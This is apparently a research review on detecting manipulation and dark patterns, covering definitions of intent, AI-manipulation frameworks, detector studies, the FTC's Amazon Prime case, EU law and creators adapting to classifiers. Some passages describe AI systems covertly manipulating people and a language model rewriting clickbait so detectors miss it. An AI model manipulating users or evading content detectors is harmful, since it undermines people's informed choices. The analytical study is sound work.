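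The best objection to requiring intent is that people can manipulate others without clearly intending to. In an example from the philosopher Kate Manne, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who, she thinks, pay her too little attention. The gifts look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend this. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Defenders of the intent requirement could reply that Joan isn't manipulative, or that her intention is unconscious. The second reply would make intent even harder to establish, because Joan herself could not report it.

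Some researchers therefore define manipulation without reference to intent. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton and colleagues (2021) do this for AI systems that use language. They concede that their definition may be too broad, since it covers a story that plays on the emotions and a joke that briefly makes the listener believe something false.

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, takes a position in between. According to Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, a person acts manipulatively if and only if two things are true:

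- The person aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a particular method.
- The person disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the other may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator in this sense need not want to trick anyone. One of Klenk's examples is a politician who offers voters sound arguments only because she expects them to win the election. By the same reasoning, a shop acts manipulatively if it chose a truthful countdown timer purely to increase sales and would have used a false one just as readily, even though the timer gives shoppers a real reason to decide by Sunday. Two identical, truthful timers could therefore differ in whether they are manipulative.

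Klenk's definition is also very broad. Parents often distract a small child instead of explaining, and officials may set a helpful default because it works better than informing people. Both count as manipulation, as does some coercion. Klenk accepts this and uses the word without implying that the influence is wrong. This is consistent, but it makes the definition a poor basis for deciding what a platform should remove. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) acknowledges that avoiding an overly broad classification of AI systems remains a key challenge.

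Looking for indifference instead of intent doesn't make a text classifier's job much easier either. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), Klenk gives the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. He doubts that anyone could reliably classify such sentences without considering the speaker's motivation or how the sentence came about.

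### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sets out four dimensions that a definition of manipulation by AI might use, but it does not settle on one definition.

| Dimension | When it is present | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Influencing people would increase the system's reward in training | The system may never act on the incentive |
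| Intent | The system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective | Researchers do not agree on how to measure this |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | It is unclear what exactly the person must be unaware of |
| Harm | The person is worse off than they would have been otherwise | The comparison depends on a guess about what would have happened, and on values |

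The team sees problems with both including and excluding intent. Suppose a system tries actions more or less at random during training, and one happens to increase its reward by influencing a person covertly and harmfully. That action would meet the other three conditions, yet the system seems to have done it by accident. Ignoring harm doesn't work well either. For example, a program that chooses the order of maths exercises has to change what students believe in order to be useful.

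The four dimensions are a good checklist, but they come with no rule for resolving conflicts between them, for example when a system has a strong incentive to manipulate people but shows no sign of planning. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus definition of manipulation. The dimensions also suggest that manipulation is hard to detect from text alone, because incentives depend on how developers trained the system, covertness depends on what the person knows, and harm depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Formal definitions of an AI system's intent exist, but applying them usually requires more information than the system's output.

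Recent work still centers on intent, or something close to it. Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. They knew the objective in their experiment because they had given it to the adviser, but someone running a detector on ordinary conversations would not.

### When two purposes produce the same page

Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable if different values of it would produce the same data. The same problem arises with intent. If an honest shop and a dishonest one produce the same page, no classifier that receives only the page can tell them apart.

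Suppose that 30% of the countdown timers on shopping sites are false, and that false and genuine timers look the same. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a timer is false, given the page:

P(false | page) = P(page | false) × 0.30 / [P(page | false) × 0.30 + P(page | genuine) × 0.70]

Because the page is equally likely whether the timer is false or genuine, P(page | false) and P(page | genuine) cancel out, and the probability that the timer is false stays at 0.30. The classifier would be most accurate if it called every timer genuine, which would be right 70% of the time, and more training data would not help.

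A shopper who comes back after the timer has run out learns more. Suppose that 90% of false timers restart with the same offer, and that 5% of genuine ones do too, perhaps because the shop decided to extend a sale. If the timer restarts:

P(false | restart) = 0.90 × 0.30 / (0.90 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) = 0.27 / 0.305 ≈ 0.89

If it doesn't restart, the probability falls to about 4%. This is why Mathur and colleagues kept revisiting the sites in their study.

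Real pages are rarely identical. Suppose the words "Hurry, almost gone!" appear beside 60% of false timers and 40% of genuine ones. Finding those words beside a timer would raise the probability that it is false from 30% to 39%. A classifier that combined many such clues might do fairly well, but it would be judging each shop by what similar-looking shops tend to do.

Even proving that a timer is false would not prove intent. Suppose six in ten false timers belong to shops that mean to mislead their customers, and four in ten to shops that never checked a plug-in's settings. The probability that a given timer is deliberately false is then 18% before it is seen to restart and 53% after one restart. Fifty more restarts could make it practically certain that the timer is false, but the probability of deliberate deception would never exceed 60%, because the careless shops' timers restart just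 as often. Raising the probability further would require evidence that differs between the two kinds of shop, such as company records.

People often infer intentions correctly from words, but they usually know who is speaking and what that person has said or done before. Sometimes the content is enough because innocent explanations are rare. Few honest strangers ask for payment in gift cards to cancel an arrest warrant, so a classifier could be right about nearly all such messages. Innocent explanations are much more common for a countdown timer or a guilt-inducing remark.

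### A news dataset labelled for malicious intent

If content often gives little evidence of intent, classifiers trained on intent labels should struggle. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to test this with MALINT, a dataset of 1,600 English-language news articles from about 50 reliable and unreliable sources. Annotators first judged whether each article was credible or disinformation, without seeing how the researchers had rated its source. They then labelled the 584 disinformation articles with any of five malicious intents that applied.

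The team trained seven small language models on the labels and prompted five larger ones. The table gives F1 scores for detecting each intent separately in 500 test articles, and includes a classifier that only counts words for comparison.

| Intent | Share of disinformation articles with this label | F1, word counts | F1, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undermining the credibility of public institutions | 55% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
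| Undermining international organisations and alliances | 40% | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Promoting social stereotypes or antagonisms | 38% | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Changing political views | 34% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Promoting anti-scientific views | 26% | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Random guessing scored between 0.12 and 0.28, so the models clearly learned something. The last column slightly overstates performance because it shows the best of twelve models for each intent. When the small models predicted all five intents together, the best reached a weighted average F1 of 0.82. That is surprisingly high given that the same model scored only 0.49 to 0.69 on the separate intents, so the separate scores seem safer to rely on.

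It is less clear what the models learned, because the annotators also had to infer intent from the articles. The team acknowledges in its guidelines that an author's intention is usually unstated and, in most cases, "can only be presumed". It therefore treats all false or manipulative information as disinformation, including falsehoods that people spread by mistake. An article by someone who sincerely believes that vaccines are part of a plot to reduce the population could get the same labels as one by a paid propagandist.

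Modzelewski and colleagues labelled intent only on the disinformation articles because they assume that credible content is free of malicious intent. But a hostile government could publish an accurate report about corruption to weaken trust in another country's institutions, and it would count as harmless in MALINT. Once an article was judged to be disinformation, annotators almost always assigned it at least one malicious intent, although they could choose none.

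The labels also depend heavily on subject matter. An article that portrays NATO as an aggressor fits the category of undermining alliances, whatever its author wanted. The word-counting classifier's score of 0.60 on anti-scientific views suggests that much of that category can be detected from vocabulary alone. The small models received only the first 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of each article, roughly a fifth of the average article, and still did about as well as the larger ones on most of the separate intents.

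Even with these clues, two annotators agreed on only 65% of the intent judgments before any discussion, compared with 85% of the credibility judgments. Neither figure is corrected for chance. Supervisors later reached more than 95% agreement through discussion, but nobody asked the authors what they had intended.

Modzelewski and colleagues also found that prompting language models to analyse intent improved their detection of disinformation. The models first classified which of the five intents applied to an article and explained why, then received this analysis with a warning that the text might hide malicious intent. Across five English datasets, the average F1 for detecting disinformation rose from 0.72 to 0.78. As with intent-aware prompting for film dialogues, the gain doesn't show that the models identified anyone's real intent. The instructions described common kinds of disinformation,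 which could help a model recognise them without any information about the author. Models generally detected disinformation better when their intent labels were correct, but some did better when their label for undermining alliances was wrong.

MALINT is therefore useful for finding articles that push familiar false narratives, and newer models may well match its labels more closely. But MALINT can't show whether a classifier can distinguish a liar from someone who is sincerely wrong. Testing this would require false articles whose authors' purposes were known from other evidence.

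### Designs that nobody chose

A design that looks like a standard dark pattern sometimes has no manipulative intent behind it. One cause is A/B testing, in which software shows different versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and compares the results. Klenk cites the designer Harry Brignull's account of tools that also install the winning version automatically. Suppose a shop tests two buttons for declining a discount, "No thanks" and "No thanks, I like paying full price". If the second leads to slightly more sign-ups, the software keeps it. Someone wrote that button, but the owner may only have asked for more sign-ups and never looked at the result.

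The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes several responses to such cases. One could say that manipulation doesn't need intent, that the software isn't manipulating anyone, or that it manipulates only in a looser sense. One could also adopt Klenk's view, or blame the designers for not taking enough care to prevent manipulative results. Blaming the designers seems the most useful in practice, because it gives a company a reason to check what its tests have selected.

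Copying can also separate a design from its original purpose. A developer might add a pre-ticked newsletter box to a shop template to collect more addresses, and thousands of shops might then use the template without noticing the box. Klenk similarly notes that a designer may follow bad design principles out of indifference, without wanting to mislead or harm anyone.

AI tools that generate interfaces could make such cases more common. In *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces*, Pandey (2026) argues that AI models learn from data full of dark patterns. A person who asks a model for "a subscription page that sells" might therefore get a faint "decline" button without asking for one. That is plausible, but the paper's experiment doesn't measure how often it happens. It tests a detector on 2,100 web pages from shops, games, educational sites and software services, and Pandey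 doesn't identify any of them as AI-generated.

The detector, DarkPatternDetector, operates a browser automatically and looks for three kinds of evidence:

- It measures the layout, flagging elements that stand out far more than the rest of the page, tasks that take more than three extra clicks, and close buttons that are nearly transparent or off-screen.
- A language model fine-tuned on 12,000 labelled phrases looks for misleading or coercive wording, which the program flags only if the text is also strongly negative or contains several urgent words.
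- The program records changes over time, such as a prompt that repeats more often when the user hesitates.

Half the test pages had dark patterns, which two experts had verified with a kappa of 0.87. The detector had a precision of 91% and a recall of 88%. Pandey reports a false positive rate of about 7% and a false negative rate of about 9%, but the precision and recall imply slightly higher rates of about 9% and 12%. The false positives included assertive but legitimate pop-ups and cookie banners, and many of the missed patterns appeared only after several clicks.

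One of the errors illustrates the identification problem. The detector flags a delay of more than half a second if it coincides with an offer to upgrade, since a company might slow down its free service to make people pay. Pandey notes that an ordinary network problem can cause the same delay. Measuring the connection's normal speed would help rule that out, but it would not show whether a delay built into the site was a sales tactic or the result of bad programming.

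### Whose intent a classifier would detect

Several people may have shaped an AI-generated page, and they may have wanted different things. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists four bases for attributing an intention to an AI system: its designers' intention, the product's purpose, the user's intention, or the system's foreseeable effects. For the subscription page with the faint "decline" button, each could give a different answer. The AI company may have wanted a generally helpful model, the page generator may exist to produce professional-looking pages, and the person who used it may have wanted more subscribers. A foreseeable effect is that some people will subscribe by mistake.

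Of these four, a classifier has the best chance with foreseeable effects, because experiments can show which designs tend to mislead people. But knowing that an effect was foreseeable doesn't establish what the owner foresaw or intended. The owner may have read the research and left the button faint on purpose, or may never have read it and not foreseen the effect.

Annotators who label such a page "intentionally manipulative" usually have to imagine a single author. A classifier trained on their labels may therefore label a page intentionally manipulative even though nobody who worked on it intended to manipulate anyone.

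## Proving intent with outside evidence, and what the law requires

A shop's records may show whether a false countdown timer was deliberate or careless, even when the page can't. Suppose again that six in ten false timers are deliberate. Investigators looking into one of them find an email in which an employee warned the owner that the timer was false, months before anyone changed it. If half of the deliberate shops have such an email and only 5% of the careless ones do, the probability that this timer is deliberate is:

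0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40) = 0.30 / 0.32 ≈ 0.94

Some records are better evidence of intent than others. A design document may state what a page was meant to achieve. A/B test logs record which versions a company compared, what it measured and which version it kept. Complaints and internal warnings show when the company learned that a design was misleading people. If it kept the design after that, it at least accepted the effect. Internal messages are the most quotable, but it is easy to read too much into them, because an employee who calls a practice shady may be objecting to it.

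### The Amazon Prime case

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, relied on such records in its case against Amazon. In its June 2023 complaint, the agency accused the company of enrolling millions of people in Prime, its paid membership, without their consent and making it hard to cancel.

People could join Amazon Prime with one or two clicks. According to the FTC, the option to buy something without joining was often harder to find, and some purchase buttons also started a subscription without making that clear. Cancelling took at least six clicks across four pages with fifteen options. These pages offered discounts, the option to turn off automatic renewal, and ways to stay. Amazon called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War, and simplified it in April 2023, shortly before the FTC sued.

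A program that went through both processes could have counted the clicks but not found the internal evidence. The complaint alleged that executives "slowed, avoided, and even undid" changes that they knew would reduce unwanted enrolments, because the changes would also hurt the company's earnings. It also alleged that an executive, when asked about dark patterns, said people who joined unknowingly would see how good Prime was and stay. When the FTC announced the settlement, it quoted employees who had called driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer".

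The alleged decisions are stronger evidence than the remarks because they concern what the company did once it knew about the problem. But they fit Klenk's idea of indifference at least as well as they fit a wish to trick anyone, because the executive apparently didn't mind whether people had chosen to join, as long as they stayed.

The most important ruling depended on the order of steps in Amazon's sign-up process, not on outside evidence of intent. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires companies selling automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms before obtaining the customer's billing information. On 17 September 2025, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken this rule by collecting the billing information first. He left other questions, such as whether cancelling was simple enough, to the jury.

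Knowledge mattered more for the penalty, because the FTC can obtain civil penalties under this law only if a company knew, or the circumstances imply that it knew, that its conduct was unlawful. The internal records would have been important evidence on that point, but the jury never decided it, because Amazon settled on 25 September, a few days into the trial. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing but agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people. It must also provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel, both of which outsiders can check without knowing Amazon's motives.

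### Intent and effect in three laws

Laws on manipulation also differ in how much they depend on intent. The table compares the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), California's privacy regulations and the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | Operative words | What a regulator has to show | What a detector can find in the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 25 | "deceives or manipulates", or "otherwise materially distorts or impairs" free and informed decisions | A deceptive or manipulative interface, or a material effect on people's choices | Design features that may have this effect |
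| California regulations, section 7004 | "has the effect of substantially subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice" | A substantial effect, with intent as one factor | Confusing wording, or a longer path to the more private option |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour | The technique, impaired decision-making, a decision the person would not otherwise have taken, and actual or likely significant harm | Possible manipulative techniques in the system's output |

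Recital 67 of the DSA, which helps to interpret the Act, describes dark patterns as practices that impair people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". A regulator can therefore bring a case without proving purpose, but it may still need facts that are not on the screen. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the DSA, partly because its blue tick suggested that X had verified an account's owner when anyone could pay for the tick. A detector could not have determined from the tick alone how X awarded it.

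Article 25 applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks. It also excludes practices already covered by the EU's data protection law or its 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, so it doesn't apply to many of the dark patterns found in ordinary shops.

The California regulations are the clearest about intent, which they call "not determinative" but "a factor to be considered". A business that did not mean to impair people's choices may still be responsible for a dark pattern if it knows about the effect and does nothing, and deliberate ignorance can also count against it. A detector's report could therefore matter, because a business that has received one can't easily say that nobody had pointed out the problem.

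The same regulations require symmetry, meaning that the path to the more private option must not be longer or more difficult than the path to the less private one. In March 2025, California's privacy regulator fined Honda $632,500, partly because refusing advertising cookies on its website took two steps and allowing them took one. A program can check compliance with a rule like this by counting steps.

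The AI Act is the hardest of the three to apply from content alone. The ban covers subliminal techniques as well as purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, while the phrase "the objective, or the effect" seems not to. In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission reduces this conflict by recognising that an AI system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or human feedback, so the provider need not have planned them. But the guidelines are not binding, and a court could interpret "purposefully" more strictly.

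Even a perfect detector of manipulative techniques would leave most of an AI Act case unproven, because showing that the techniques impaired people's decisions and were likely to cause harm usually requires an experiment or evidence from users.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would fill some of the gaps left by the DSA. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The regulation would keep the existing bans on misleading and aggressive practices and add rules on dark patterns, addictive design and several other subjects.

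Article 10(1) would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the wording resembles the DSA's but covers every trader with an online interface. The word "likely" makes this mainly a test of effect. A regulator would have to show how the design tends to affect people, but not why the company chose it or that it had already misled a particular customer.

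An annex would also ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances, and the Commission could extend the list without a new law. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups.

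A regulator would not have to prove a blacklisted practice's effect on consumers either. The list should therefore be the most useful part of the proposal for anyone building a detector, though a program could confirm only some of the items, such as pre-ticked extras, from the page alone.

Purpose matters more in the rules on addictive design. Article 17 recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI can encourage compulsive or excessive use. In Stanciuc's paraphrase, services would have to let people turn off features "designed, or reasonably foreseen" to encourage compulsive use, so either purpose or a foreseeable effect would be enough to trigger this duty. A company's own experiments could be important evidence of both. If its tests showed that autoplay kept people watching long after they had meant to stop, the company would struggle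 to argue that the effect was unforeseeable.

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A practice could therefore be unfair because it keeps people scrolling, even if they never buy anything.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, criticises the rules on addictive design on two grounds. It argues that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also describe people's enjoyment of books and television (ITIF, 2026). The second objection is more serious for detection, because a program can easily find autoplay but can't determine how much viewing is excessive. The first matters less, because people may want to turn off a feature that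 wastes their time even if they aren't addicted to it.

Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks an off switch is too weak. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly over concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that, as with cookie banners, confusing settings will frustrate people until politicians weaken the law. In *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, Meineck (2026) also argues that the proposal is too soft on addictive mechanisms.

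Article 29 might help with confusing settings. Sibony and colleagues list it as an outright ban on conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. A company that put the off switch five menus deep could presumably break this rule, and a program could count the menus. It is less clear whether offering a switch would help a company defend a feature that is still manipulative, and Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to rule out that defense.

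None of this is law yet. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to negotiate the text and could change any of it. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) write in *Digitalregeln* that the Act is scheduled to be fully binding by 2030 at the latest, and that the DSA's rules would take precedence where the two overlap.

### What regulators want from a detector

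Regulators already use software to look for dark patterns, but mostly not in the way researchers imagine. Rossi and Parkin (2026), in *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, interviewed nine EU practitioners between January and April 2025. Three worked for consumer protection agencies, three for data protection agencies, and one each for a policy-making organisation, an NGO and a business. The sample is small, and Rossi and Parkin found participants partly through personal contacts, but few people do this work.

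The title comes from a practitioner at a consumer protection agency, who said that the mention of a dark pattern meant nothing without a breach of the law. If a detector reports "confirmshaming, 92%", a lawyer still has to work out which provision, if any, the button might violate. The same practitioner said that regulators "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years". Regulators therefore tend to run campaigns against specific practices for which the law is clear and the evidence is strong. A tool that finds many kinds of dark pattern with moderate accuracy doesn't fit this approach well.

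The evidence also has to withstand a challenge in court. Investigators need to show what was on the page, when it was there and how they recorded it, so they take time-stamped screenshots and record whole visits on video. The choice of browser can matter too, because another person must be able to reproduce the result. Rossi and Parkin examined nine academic tools and found that most did not time-stamp the data they collected. Tools built on commercial language models had further problems, because an agency can't fully inspect how such a model reached its answer and may not be allowed to send it confidential material.

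The nine practitioners had mixed opinions of language models. One was surprised that a model found more possible dark patterns than the agency's staff had on the same websites. The staff disagreed with some of its findings but thought many were worth considering. Other practitioners reported hallucinations, such as a tool wrongly flagging information as missing. None thought that a legal process could rely on automated tools alone.

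Automated flags are most useful early on, when an agency is checking thousands of websites and deciding which to examine. A false alarm at that stage wastes some staff time, but one in a formal decision could lose the agency its case. Software can also do repetitive work such as saving screenshots, and it can find clear violations such as a missing "reject" button. All nine academic tools could help with these broad sweeps, but only four, all designed for cookie banners, could also help screen for legal violations or establish them.

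Even screening carries a legal risk that accuracy figures don't measure, because some agencies have to show that they chose their targets impartially. One practitioner warned that an agency might pursue certain practices simply because tools for detecting them were easier to build. A company with a pushy but truthful message about stock levels could then attract more attention than one that hides its cancellation page.

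After a classifier flags a design, people have to gather evidence that the page does not contain. For a low-stock message, they may ask the shop for its inventory. Investigators can also send written requests, question people or make unannounced inspections (dawn raids), which may produce internal records like those the FTC used against Amazon. One agency also surveys consumers and tests people's bodily responses, such as stress, to help decide whether a design is manipulative.

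Practitioners disagreed on how much intent matters. One at a data protection agency said an intention to mislead had to be "striking" before a design counted as a dark pattern, while others cared only whether the design broke a rule. Agencies often start by writing to smaller businesses, because the owner may have installed a dark pattern from an outside supplier without realising it. Some agencies later check whether the business changed the design and whether the old one has come back. If it has, the letter is evidence that the owner knew about the dark pattern.

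## What happens when creators adapt to the classifier

A business that receives a regulator's letter about a design can remove the design or replace it with another that has the same effect. Creators who know or can guess what a classifier detects have the same choice. Most published accuracy figures come from content whose creators weren't trying to evade the classifier being tested, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate it would be if creators did try.

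### Strategic classification

Parents of successful pupils tend to own more books. If schools used the number of books at home to choose pupils, parents could buy an attic full of unread ones, and the number would stop predicting anything. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, use this example to introduce a game between two players. Jury publishes a classifier f. Contestant sees it and can change the content before Jury classifies it. A Contestant with content x picks the version x′ with the highest value of:

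f(x′) − c(x, x′)

The first term is the reward for the classification, and the second is the cost of changing x into x′. Hardt and colleagues set the reward at +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. Contestant therefore makes the lowest-cost change that wins acceptance, provided its cost is below 2. A Jury that expects this can set a stricter standard, which undeserving candidates can't reach at a cost below 2. But deserving candidates just above the old standard may then have to make changes too.

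Some changes are welcome. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes *gaming*, which changes the score but not the thing it is supposed to measure, from *improvement*, which changes both. If a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects, some people will contribute more to get the job. They are improving if contributing makes them better engineers, and gaming if good engineers just happen to contribute more. Applicants do the same thing in both cases, so the company can't tell from their scores whether they are improving or gaming.

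A creator who deletes "You won't believe" from the headline "You won't believe what the mayor just did" is gaming the classifier if readers still don't learn what the mayor did. Changing it to "Mayor resigns over expenses" would improve the headline itself.

### A worked example

Suppose a publisher can choose between three headlines for the same article. The bait headline would get 10,000 clicks, a cosmetic rewrite without the usual clickbait phrases would get 9,000, and an honest headline would get 6,000. All three take about the same effort to write. The platform demotes anything its classifier flags, which removes 80% of the clicks.

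| Headline | Clicks with no classifier | Classifier reads style | Classifier compares headline with article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bait | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Cosmetic rewrite | 9,000 | 9,000 | 1,800 |
| Honest | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

If the classifier checks only style, the cosmetic rewrite is the publisher's best option, since it loses only a tenth of its clicks. Flagged posts would disappear, and the platform might conclude that the policy had worked, even though readers were still clicking on headlines that withheld the point. An honest headline becomes the best option if the classifier can detect when a headline doesn't match the article.

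A real classifier would miss some cases. If it catches a share q of both the bait and the cosmetic rewrites, the bait headline earns 10,000 × (1 − 0.8q) clicks on average, which is less than 6,000 only if q is above 50%. Even with a perfect classifier, bait would still be the best choice if demotion removed less than 40% of the clicks. A platform can compensate for a mediocre detector with a harsher penalty, but honest publishers then lose more whenever the detector wrongly flags them.

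### Clickbait rewritten by a language model

Language models have made cosmetic rewrites very easy. In *Emotion-Aware Clickbait Attack in Social Media*, Hasan, Soumik and Shahid (2026) used a language model to rewrite clickbait headlines in several styles, then tested two fine-tuned detectors on the results. The first, which their tables call RoBERTa and their methods section calls DeBERTa, caught 99.98% of the original headlines but only 46.8% of the formal rewrites. BERT's detection rate fell from 99.9% to 85.3%.

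The starting scores are suspiciously high. The headlines came from the Clickbait Challenge 2017, where the winning entry found only 65% of the clickbait. Hasan and colleagues trained their detectors on the full dataset and tested them on clickbait from that dataset, and they don't mention setting any headlines aside for testing. The training data therefore probably included the test headlines and their labels. If so, some of the drop in scores would have happened with any unfamiliar headlines, whatever their style.

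The rewrites in a clickbait style support the same conclusion. They should have been about as easy to recognise as the originals, but RoBERTa caught only 73.7% of them. RoBERTa's detection rate for the formal rewrites was 27 percentage points lower than for the clickbait-style rewrites, and 53 points lower than for the originals. For BERT, the gaps were 12 and 15 points. The smaller gaps are probably closer to the effect of style alone.

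The test also contained only clickbait, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. BERT may have done better simply because it flags more readily. The team also reports 15,999 clickbait items, although the whole Challenge collection had fewer than 10,000. ClickGuard's version of the data had a similar surplus, so a mislabelled copy may be in circulation.

The abstract gives misclassification rates of 2.58% to 30.63%, but these compare only the rewrites with the lowest and highest scores on the team's formula for curiosity. The rates for the different styles range from 1.4% to 53.2%.

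A bigger problem is that a headline rewritten in a formal tone may no longer be clickbait. Hasan and colleagues say the rewrites keep the original meaning, but they don't describe anyone rating them again. A rewrite like "An actor has taken an unexpected step" still hides what happened, so a detector should flag it. Another rewrite might remove an exaggeration and leave an accurate headline, which a detector should pass. Without new labels, we can't tell how much of the fall came from detectors missing clickbait and how much came from headlines that were no longer clickbait. The study does show that a change of tone is enough to change many of a detector's decisions.

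### Noise, drift and deliberate adaptation

Robustness tests often use random changes, like the typos and shuffled words that barely affected ClickGuard's scores. Random changes are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. Ordinary drift in news subjects and slang has a direction, but the detector doesn't influence it. For example, a detector trained on tweets from 2016 and 2017 had no training examples for many of the names in this week's headlines.

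Deliberate adaptation is harder to withstand because creators can keep using the versions that get through. Suppose a detector has a 90% chance of catching each rewrite, independently of the others. A creator who tries ten rewrites and can see which ones the platform demotes has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one that gets through.

A/B testing can favor headlines that the detector misses even when no one is trying to evade it, because demoted headlines get fewer clicks and so tend to lose. A change that makes content harder to detect therefore doesn't prove that its maker meant to deceive the platform.

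### How publishers respond to demotion

*Algorithms and Online News* (Chiou and Tucker, 2025) compares the visits that 136 news sites received from Facebook, before and after it began demoting engagement bait in December 2017, with those from Twitter, which made no such change. Visits from Facebook fell by about 14% relative to Twitter, although the estimate is statistically weak. (The paper also gives the fall as 24%, which is an arithmetic slip.) The loss was concentrated in the newest quarter of the sites, where the paper's coefficients imply a fall of about 37%.

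Sites that were good at search engine optimisation (designing pages to rank highly in search results) seemed to recover by January, while the others didn't. Chiou and Tucker suggest that the successful sites either found equally effective replacements for engagement bait or gamed the new algorithm in some other way. Traffic figures can't settle this, because they don't show what the sites posted.

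On 19 July 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its feed to show less political content. In *Platforms as Editors* (2025), Yikang Shen matched Facebook posts by major US newspapers with the print headlines for the same articles and scored both for political slant, based on phrases that Democrats and Republicans use in Congress. In the three weeks before the announcement, each unit of slant in a print headline was associated with 0.34 units in the Facebook post. In the three weeks after, it was associated with 0.63 units. The newspapers posted as often as before, and the emotional tone of their posts didn't measurably change.

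The Facebook versions had therefore become more like the print headlines, though not necessarily more neutral. Shen argues that editors had been adjusting the slant to reach more people on Facebook and stopped when political posts began reaching fewer. Average views fell by about 27% over the same period. This is good evidence that publishers change their wording within weeks when the rewards change. It is weaker evidence about evasion, because Facebook was demoting political content in general, and the newspapers seem to have put less effort into Facebook rather than disguising their political stories.

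### Cookie banners after the rules tightened

Cookie banners have a longer record because web archives keep old versions of pages. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, replayed archived pages from 11,364 websites in 30 European countries. Their measure of compliance, based on whether a banner had a "reject all" button, rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. It was higher in countries with more active regulators. In December 2021, for example, the French regulator penalised Google and Meta for not putting a reject button beside the accept button, and Google then changed its banner across the EU. Warberg, Lefrere and colleagues (2023) followed 911 websites for 18 months and also concluded that outside shocks may bring banners at least nominally closer to what the law intended.

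When regulators made the reject button a target, many more sites added one, which helps anyone who wants to refuse cookies. These sites were responding to the law and not to a classifier, but a reject button is a feature that a program can check for.

Sites may have kept steering users toward "accept" in other ways. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an earlier study of the 500 most popular German websites, in which 86% of those with a reject option used visual nudges toward acceptance, such as a brighter "accept" button. A program that only counted clicks would pass many of these banners. But the sites may have highlighted "accept" before they added "reject", so the figure doesn't show that they replaced one tactic with another.

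Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, argue that dark patterns have evolved under regulatory pressure into forms that older detectors miss. Their program, UMBRA, looks for ten established patterns and nine newer ones, including:

- charging people to refuse tracking
- making consent hard to withdraw
- offering a "reject" button that doesn't stop the tracking

UMBRA detects the last of these by rejecting the cookies and checking which ones the site sets anyway. Analysing the banner's wording could not reveal this. The team reports 99% accuracy on banners it labelled itself and found the newer patterns widespread across 14,000 websites.

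The evidence that sites moved to these patterns to avoid detection is thinner. One of the nine is the lack of a plain-language definition of cookies on the first screen, which could easily be an oversight. Finding that a pattern is common today also doesn't show what it replaced. To show a shift, researchers would have to follow the same sites before and after enforcement and record both the old and the new patterns. Dimova and colleagues followed sites over time but left out cookie walls, which make people accept tracking to enter a site, because countries interpret the law on them differently. A shift towards walls would therefore not appear in their figures.

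### Retraining and monitoring

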